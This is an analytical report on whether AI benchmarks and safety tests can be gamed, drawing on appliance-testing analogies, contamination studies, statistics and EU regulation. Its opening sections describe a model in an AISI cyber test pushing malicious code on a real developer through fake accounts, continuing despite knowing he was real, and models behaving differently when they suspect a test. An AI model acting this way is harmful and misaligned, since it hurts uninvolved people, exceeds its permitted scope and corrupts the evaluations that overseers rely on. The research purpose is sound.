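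The gap has at least two possible causes. The question may have prompted the model to consider that it was being tested, which it had not done while working, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. The second explanation is becoming harder to dismiss. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

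A model can suspect that a scenario is simulated without suspecting that its behaviour is being tested, and the two suspicions can skew the result in opposite directions. The test overstates the danger if the model believes nobody can get hurt and so does things it would refuse to do to real people. But a model may also hold back because it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, in which case the test understates the danger.

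Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation can therefore still attack real people, as happened in one of AISI's own tests.

### The attack on a real developer

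In July 2026, AISI tested how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

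According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that faulty instructions for some tasks put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network.

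Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the worst run in a simulator without internet access. They picked up the run just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and gave the model a summary of the work so far. To this summary they added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was using the real internet. They tested nine versions of the summary, from no added statements to all 16, and let the model continue 25 times from each. Separately, they asked the model directly about the attack.

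After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. With an added section that told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have done well on a safety test made up only of questions. Such a test is unrepresentative because answering a question about harm is a different task from spending hours on a difficult problem and then giving up the only approach that seems to work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over less well to long tasks, but they could not check this without details of how Anthropic had trained it.

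Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in cases where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

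Mythos 5 often defended its plan with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes also treated the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the correct year. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They therefore suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the goal of finishing the task influences what the model concludes about the facts.

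### Why newer models attacked less

To find out how common such attacks were, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and examined its reasoning in runs where it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted attacks | Main reason for stopping |
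|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
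| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the fall in attacks, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

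A rough calculation shows how much test recognition would have to explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, but otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. Then

attack rate = 60% × share of runs without suspicion

Test recognition can explain the whole fall in attacks only if it happens in almost every run. To get an attack rate of 0.3%, the model would have to suspect a test in more than 99% of runs. For Opus 5, with a rate of 1%, the figure is about 98%. If the models write down a suspicion in clearly fewer runs, either they often recognise a test without writing it down or something else has also reduced the attacks.

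Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse in the replay of the July incident. They rarely started an attack in the 100 scenarios, but in the replay they often continued the one that Mythos 5 had begun. The two tests are not directly comparable, because preparations also counted as continuing the attack in the replay, but the contrast suggests that the low rates don't carry over to every situation. Abandoning a plan may be harder for a model than rejecting one at the start, or the replay may have looked more real because it used the record of an actual incident.

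Better experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could write pairs of scenarios with the same opportunity for harm but fewer signs of a test in one of them. If attacks rise when the signs disappear, recognition was suppressing them.
- They could start from records of ordinary work and simulate only the dangerous part, so that the model sees a genuine history.
- They could weaken the internal signals that a model uses to represent being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.
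- The developer could train two copies of a model, with and without the new safety training, and compare them in runs where they are equally suspicious.

Each of these experiments has a weakness. A model may notice clues that the researchers missed, and changing its internal signals may also affect other behaviour. The last experiment would show most directly whether the training worked, but usually only the developer can run it. Comparing runs where a model suspects a test with runs where the same model doesn't is not enough, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most obviously harmful.

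AISI's simulator was not realistic enough to convince every model. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% may therefore differ from its rate on the real internet. But its attacks broke the rules of the task even if it believed the targets were simulated, and in July Mythos 5 had wrongly believed that its targets were simulated.

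Good results are harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. A model could produce that result whether it behaves well everywhere or only when it recognises a test. The sample is also too small to rule out rare attacks. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which by the usual 95% bound is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. The runs used only 100 different scenarios, so the bound for new scenarios could be as high as 3%.

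None of these figures measures how often models carry out attacks in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity tasks. After similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic argued that such behaviour was unlikely when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its released models would add protection. This is a reasonable objection to applying the 60% figure to office work, but it is weaker for long, difficult tasks in which a model has many ways to break the rules.

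### Can a model have a defeat device without a designer?

In car regulation, a *defeat device* is a component that detects an emissions test and changes how the engine runs to get a better result. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI models and argues that training can produce such a device without anyone intending it. The definition has three elements:

- a *discriminator*, a property of the input that is more or less common in tests than in ordinary use;
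- a concealed *swap*, meaning that the model behaves differently when that property is present and neither the model nor its operator has declared this;
- a *gap*, meaning that the model does better on the test's stated criterion than in ordinary use.

Like the international refrigerator standard's definition of a circumvention device, this definition doesn't mention intent, so it can apply to a model that behaves differently in two situations even if no designer wanted it to. This is useful for AI because even the developer may not know why the model's behavior differs.

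But the definition is too broad. Suppose that test questions are shorter than the questions users ask, and that a model answers short questions better. Length differs between tests and ordinary use, the model's answers depend on it, nobody has declared this, and the test score is higher. All three conditions hold, although the model has not detected the test. Ferrara tries to exclude such cases as incidental, arguing that no property of the input causes the change in behaviour, but in this example the length of the question causes it.

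A better definition would require the model to respond to a sign of testing when the task stays the same. Researchers could check this by changing only that sign, as in a modified appliance test. Ferrara's proposed detection method, which varies one kind of trigger at a time, comes close to this and is more convincing than the formal definition.

Ferrara's requirement of concealment also makes some cases hard to classify. It excludes a model that openly says it is refusing a request because the request looks like a test. Some newer Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, so it is unclear whether their behaviour would count as concealed. In either case, the score may not reflect how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

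Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena was a golden sample, though Ferrara counts it among defeat devices. Meta submitted a different model from the one it released, so neither model had to change its behaviour when tested. The remedy is to test the released model instead of looking for a hidden trigger.

The comparison with appliances fits the effect on the score better than the cause. An engineer who programs a refrigerator to detect a test knows what it detects and why, but a model can come to detect tests without anyone programming it to. It may have learned in training that certain kinds of scenario call for good behaviour, or it may respond to strange situations with caution that users would also want. It may also behave worse because it treats the people involved as fictional. LG's refrigerator mode and the dimming televisions lowered measured consumption during the test, whereas a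 model's score can rise or fall when it responds to signs of a test.

Calling something a "defeat device" also accuses its maker of a violation, because that is what the term means in car regulation. Ferrara chose it partly for that reason. The term fits a developer that deliberately trains a model to recognise tests and behave differently in them, but not one whose model learned to do this without the developer noticing. Whether the second developer should have a legal duty to check for this behaviour is a separate question.

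### What safety scores measure

Even if a model doesn't recognise a test, its score may reflect something other than safety. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures the quality it is named for.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined the results of ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score for each of dozens of models, then checked how closely safety scores followed it. Many followed it closely. More capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, for example, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work and still announce progress on safety.

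A correlation of this kind weakens the claim that the developer's safety work caused the improvement, though the test still has some value, since a model that knows more may mislead people less. If the correlation between a safety score and general capability is 0.8, capability statistically accounts for 64% of the variation in safety scores between models. A better measure of safety work would be how far a model's safety score exceeds the score its capability predicts.

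In AISI's more recent results, more capable models sometimes behaved worse. The attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because weaker models can't carry out an attack even if they try. The later Claude models did not follow this pattern, either because their training was better or because they had become better at recognising tests. If better recognition is the reason, greater capability has again improved safety scores without making behaviour safer.

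GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% on AISI's test, but the scores don't mean the same thing. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A version of the test with fewer obstacles could show whether GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking or was unable to.

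## Do size, openness and constant change protect AI test suites?

The European refrigerator test uses two room temperatures, both public. An AI benchmark may have 10,000 questions, some of them secret, and its developers may replace them within a year. These differences make some kinds of gaming harder, but none prevents gains that appear only on the test. Publishing questions with their answers also creates a problem that appliance regulators never had.

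### Size and chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong,

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

A score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points on a test of 500 questions but only 0.4 points on a test of 10,000, so a two-point lead over another model on the larger test is very unlikely to be luck.

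The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and in large benchmarks they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. MGSM's 2,500 mathematics questions are 250 problems in ten languages, and by the same calculation they give about as much precision as 700 independent questions.

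Comparing two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. For two models that each score about 80% on 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if their results are uncorrelated and 1.8 points if the correlation is 0.5. Even so, rankings often place one model above another when the difference in their scores could easily be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

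### Thousands of questions of one kind

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't protect it if a model's gain comes from something all the questions share, such as their format. Suppose a developer tunes a model to that format and gains three points that don't carry over to real use. On 10,000 questions, a three-point lead is about five standard errors. The large test makes the false lead look certain, because a significance test only rules out chance.

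The size of a test suite does block the simplest kind of fitting. A washing-machine designer can tune a machine to each of the few official loads, but a developer can't tune a model to each of 10,000 questions unless the model trains on them. If every question has four options and comes from the same sort of exam, though, the developer can tune the model to that format, just as the designer can tune a machine to a single official load.

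*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven public models given extra training for SWE-bench with the models they came from. On four other programming benchmarks, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in the other 10. Chance could produce that split, so it doesn't prove that the training did harm, but there is no sign that the gains on SWE-bench carried over.

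Changing the format can also lower scores, even when the questions stay the same. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025), models had to answer two multiple-choice questions at once by picking the right combination of answers, and their performance dropped sharply. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that gets 90% of single questions right would get both right only about 81% of the time. Only a larger drop would suggest that the model depended on the familiar format.

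### Publishing the test and publishing the answers

Appliance test procedures are public too, but a manufacturer that knows the laboratory heats the room to 32 °C still has to build a refrigerator that uses little electricity in that room, even if it does so only through a trick in the controller. An AI model can get a benchmark question right just by reproducing a memorized answer.

Contamination is still happening. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input, which is hard to explain except by contamination. The paper also reports that, on a task about musical harmony, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks but the instructions leave out. This is weaker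 evidence, because a model could have learned such ranges from music textbooks.

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders check them for errors. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and has published only twelve of its problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch released a new version in June after correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. If more of the problems had been public, mathematicians might have found many of these errors sooner.

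*Held-out test sets*, whose items developers can't use to train or select models, avoid the worst of the contamination, but testers can't always keep them secret. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, kept their GSM1k arithmetic problems private, unlike the original GSM8k problems, which are public. To test commercial models, however, they had to send the questions to the companies' servers. Although they believed that companies typically don't train on such data, they held back a few problems in case the rest leaked.

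A secret set also can't stop developers from training on the same kind of question. ARC-AGI is one attempt to deal with this. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), François Chollet designed it in 2019 to test general reasoning with novel tasks that resist memorisation. The solver must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples, so the answer to one puzzle is little help with the next. But developers can study the public puzzles and train on thousands of similar ones. It is unclear, according to the same report, whether higher scores show better abstract reasoning or better methods for this kind of puzzle. Held-out puzzles of the same kind can't settle that, because either would raise scores on them too.

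### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A held-out set also requires trust in whoever holds it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of them had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

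In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch defended itself by saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training. Outsiders can't verify such a promise. A developer could also benefit without training on the solutions, by using them to choose the best of several versions of a model.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give separate results for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for the held-out ones, so the two sets can be compared. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, and the other three tiers are easier.

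| Model and level | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 problems | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The Tier 4 results are the opposite of what training on the solutions would produce. In Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the direction such training would produce, but its standard error is about 7.5 points, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, and these results predate the June corrections. It would be better to compare these gaps with those of other companies' models, which had no access to any of the solutions. But with only 20 or 53 held-out problems, that comparison could still miss a test-only gain of several points.

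### How quickly benchmarks wear out

AI benchmarks rarely last as long as the 2007 television clip, which American laboratories used for over a decade. The first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 came out in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% little more than a year after that first version. Some of the last jump may be due to the corrections, since correct answers had been marked wrong where the answer key was in error.

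A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks with an index:

saturation index = exp(−(lead of the best model over the fifth-best / standard error of that lead)²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years.

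The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of items to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, so a benchmark with 10,000 items counts as having 100. If its top five models score between 88% and 90%, the index is about 0.8, even though that two-point gap is more than four standard errors when all 10,000 items are counted. When the researchers used the full number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index. The formula also makes larger benchmarks look less saturated for the same gap in scores, which partly explains the finding that size protects against saturation.

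They also found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so the study could hardly have detected even a large benefit from secrecy. A private benchmark can also saturate without inflated scores, simply because the models have learned to do the task.

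### Replacing the questions

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) presents a programming benchmark that regularly gains new problems. Each problem has a release date, so a tester can use only those released after a model's training cutoff. If the model does much worse on these than on earlier problems, contamination is a likely reason. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that some models did score sharply lower on the later problems.

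Leaving out old problems makes the score noisier. According to the overview, LiveCodeBench's limited size causes variation of 1–1.5%. But if only 100 problems are recent enough to test a new model, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points.

Replacing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose model A scores 70% on the spring problems and model B scores 71% on the autumn ones. They look about equal, but A scores only 62% on the autumn problems, nine points behind B. A's lower score may mean that the autumn problems are harder or that A had learned some of the spring ones. To tell which, the tester needs an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. Zhang and colleagues ran this check on GSM1k with two models from before GSM8k's release. Both scored about the same on the two sets, suggesting that the sets were similarly difficult.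 In a few years, though, such old models may be too weak to solve any of the new questions.

Writing new questions and grading the answers also takes a lot of work. Even for primary-school arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205 after three rounds of review and a final step to match the size of the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days just to grade the answers to a recent test of mathematical proofs.

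Test makers can also avoid leaked answers by asking questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a public set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The set is closer to an appliance test because everyone can read the questions and there are no solutions to copy.

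The score is coarse, however. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Those two results are certain, but a lead of two is too small to rank the models reliably. GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five in further attempts, which together with the original run cost over $220,000 in computing. The test will also become less useful as its problems are solved. Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the 68 as solved, by people or by AI. Testers can drop these for any model trained on data from after the solutions appeared, but that leaves fewer questions. For a related collection of open problems, Epoch AI removes each problem once someone solves it and gives models no percentage score, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

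### How repeated scores reveal a test set

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable when people keep getting scores from it, because every score contains a little information about the answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated records with 10,000 random attributes each and randomly gave each record one of two labels, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. They put half the records in a training set and half in a holdout set.

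A simulated analyst then kept only the attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule got over 63% of the labels right on the holdout set, though its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst had used the holdout records to approve each attribute, even though it had never trained on them in the usual sense.

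Their remedy is Thresholdout, a program that lets the analyst check results against the holdout set without seeing it directly. When a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout data, the program only confirms that they are close. Otherwise it gives the holdout result with random noise added. The analyst can then make an enormous number of checks, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, but the accuracy it reported was off by up to four points.

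Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied public rankings in machine-learning contests, where a participant can exploit the scores without knowing anything about the subject:

1. Submit many sets of random answers to the yes-or-no questions.
2. Keep the sets that score better than 50%.
3. Submit the majority answer to each question.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random sets, a rough calculation gives a final score of about 61%. On new questions it would be 50%.

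The Ladder is a rule that releases a participant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise shows the old best again. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Small random improvements then reveal almost nothing. Under the attack above, the error of an ordinary ranking grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large after 10,000 submissions as after 100. The worst-case limit on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter over the same range.

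The protection assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that privately tests many variants of a model resembles a participant with many accounts.

No serious developer would submit random answers, but choosing between versions of a model by their test scores also leaks information about the test, only more slowly. At a score near 80%, picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions, as in the Chatbot Arena example, adds about 3.6 points on a 500-question test but only 0.8 on a 10,000-question test. The gain is smaller if the versions make similar mistakes. A larger test therefore protects against this kind of gain, which appears only in the test score.

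### Old rankings on new questions

In practice, repeated use has sometimes done much less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest on photo quality and got almost the same ranking as the organisers, because there had been little overfitting. They suggest that people who use a test only to see whether their latest version is clearly better are already following the Ladder's rule.

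The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image-recognition models for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

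| Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Difference | 26.4 points | 28.2 points |

If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have lost more on the new ones than earlier models did, but they lost slightly less. The estimated test-only gain is −1.8 points, so there is no sign of fitting. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest ones. Small choices in how people selected the photographs had changed the scores by as much as five years of progress, but by nearly the same amount for every model.

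Results for language models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues modelled GSM1k on the ImageNet study and took care to match the difficulty of the new problems to the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models' losses varied, whereas on ImageNet all the models had lost about the same amount. Some models' scores fell by up to 8%, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models' scores barely changed.

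Models that were more likely to generate the old problems also tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones, which suggests memorisation. But contamination doesn't always produce a large gain that is limited to the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company had removed test problems from only that model's training data. They think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them.

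Other studies found stable rankings for language models. *YourBench* (2025) describes a program that generated new questions in the style of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The eight models tested scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, but their ranking by average score was identical. Agreement on individual subjects was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions of six benchmarks lowered scores but left the rankings largely unchanged.

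*Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, objects that rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data. ImageNet broadly met this condition because researchers shared a training set. Language-model developers choose their own training data, which may contain the test. A ranking that holds up on reworded questions also may not hold for other work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* found that the order of models could change from one programming task to another.

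A ranking of language models by average score is therefore probably more trustworthy than the scores themselves, especially when the gaps are large. But the ImageNet result doesn't justify assuming that every model's score is inflated by the same amount.

### Kilowatt-hours and "reasoning"

Laboratories may disagree about how to test a refrigerator, but they agree on what a kilowatt-hour is, and an electricity meter in the kitchen will show if the label is wrong. "Reasoning" and "safety" have no such unit or meter. When two reasoning benchmarks rank the same models differently, one of them may be bad, or they may measure different abilities that share a name.

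This is the problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, examines for language-model benchmarks. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to test qualities they can't observe directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two of the usual checks to 56 benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same quality give similar results. *Discriminant validity* means that a test's results match those of tests of the same quality more closely than those of tests of other qualities. If a reasoning test agreed better with a vocabulary test than with other reasoning tests, its name would be misleading.

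The difference from appliances is limited, because energy labels also contain quantities that people have to define. The dishwasher that held 16 place settings only in the laboratory looked more efficient because of how the test counted dishes. Some AI claims are also as definite as a meter reading, such as the claim that a proof passes Lean's checks. But if a developer describes success on such a test as evidence of "reasoning" in general, nobody can measure how much of the gain is limited to the test without first deciding where else the improvement should appear.

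### Models that change after the test

A refrigerator's controls normally stay the same after it leaves the factory. Some modern products do change after sale, like the televisions whose power use rose by about a third after software updates, but AI models change routinely. A developer can replace the model, its instructions or its tools while customers keep using the product under the same name.

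In April 2025, Epoch measured OpenAI's o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, well below the figure OpenAI had announced the previous December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that the December figure came from a pre-release version and that the number of problems in FrontierMath had since changed. Because of these differences, customers could not take the December figure as a measurement of the model they got, and the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

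The scaffold can also change between tests. When GPT-5.2 Pro kept running out of time in Epoch's usual software, staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, where the model scored a record 31%. This result is arguably closer to what a ChatGPT user would see, but it is less comparable with the scores of models tested in the usual way.

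## Which appliance remedies could be applied to AI claims?

Most appliance remedies depend on an official test procedure, and neither the EU nor the United States has one for general-purpose AI models. But developers, governments and outside testers already use parts of these remedies, and in a few places a benchmark score now has legal consequences.

### Where a score has legal force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page in its online guide to the law, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with tools that include benchmarks. The article doesn't name a benchmark or a pass mark. The only number it gives is for computing power. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities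 if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that benchmarks for this purpose should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks.

Scores have a more direct effect under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it scores no higher on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no other reason to think the risk has grown. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk.

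This rule resembles a refrigerator's minimum standard, except that the favourable score is a low one, which a model can get by chance. Suppose a new model is truly two points better than the old one at a dangerous task, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, as on a typical 500-item test. The new model will then score no higher than the old one about one time in five. The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but leaves its size to the developer.

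European law also gives a special status to harmonised standards, which CENELEC and its sister organisation CEN write. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it complies with the corresponding rules. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026. By October, only one had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. That standard covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems, not how to test a model. The lack of standards was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

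The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code instead, but following the code does not bring the same legal presumption. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the standards organisations to work more openly. Appliance standards raise the same concern, because industry dominates the writing of those too.

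American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released as a draft for public comment in January 2026, advises on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July 2026, nine national governments and the EU built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide mostly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which many safety claims depend on.

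The closest thing to an energy label for AI is AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024. It sends a chatbot about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, and other AI models judge the replies. Like the energy efficiency index, the grade is relative to a reference, which is the failure rate of openly available models. In the first version, a chatbot earned "Good" if its failure rate was between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. If the reference rate was 4%, for example, a "Good" chatbot could fail on 2% to 6% of prompts. The prompts were single messages, so the grade is weak evidence about long conversations or agents.

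Developers' own safety frameworks fall between law and advertising. The code requires each company that signs it to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and to release a model only if the company judges the risk acceptable. A score can therefore block a release, but the company sets the tiers, chooses the tests and interprets the result, as if a refrigerator manufacturer set the limits for its own energy classes.

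A benchmark score in a launch announcement is only a claim, but general laws against misleading advertising may still apply to it, as the Australian competition authority's action over LG's refrigerators suggests.

### A ban on test-specific behaviour

The EU's 2024 ecodesign law presumes circumvention when a product detects a test and changes its performance. This presumption would be too broad for AI, because many models can recognise a test, and their behaviour may change for reasons their developers neither chose nor understand.

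The code, by contrast, counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, and requires developers to use testing methods that minimise this risk. The duty therefore falls on whoever runs the test, and the model's behaviour is not itself a violation.

A ban would work better if it covered only deliberate acts. It could forbid developers to train on known test items, to submit a different version from the one they release without saying so, or to train a model to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Investigators could check compliance using training records, whereas appliance regulators seldom had equivalent evidence. If a model learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, the developer could be required to measure and report the effect.

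A duty to report should cover differences in a model's behaviour between matched scenarios with and without signs of a test. If a law instead penalised models for writing that they suspect a test, the easiest way to comply would be to train them not to write it. The suspicion might remain, and testers would lose one of the few ways to notice it.

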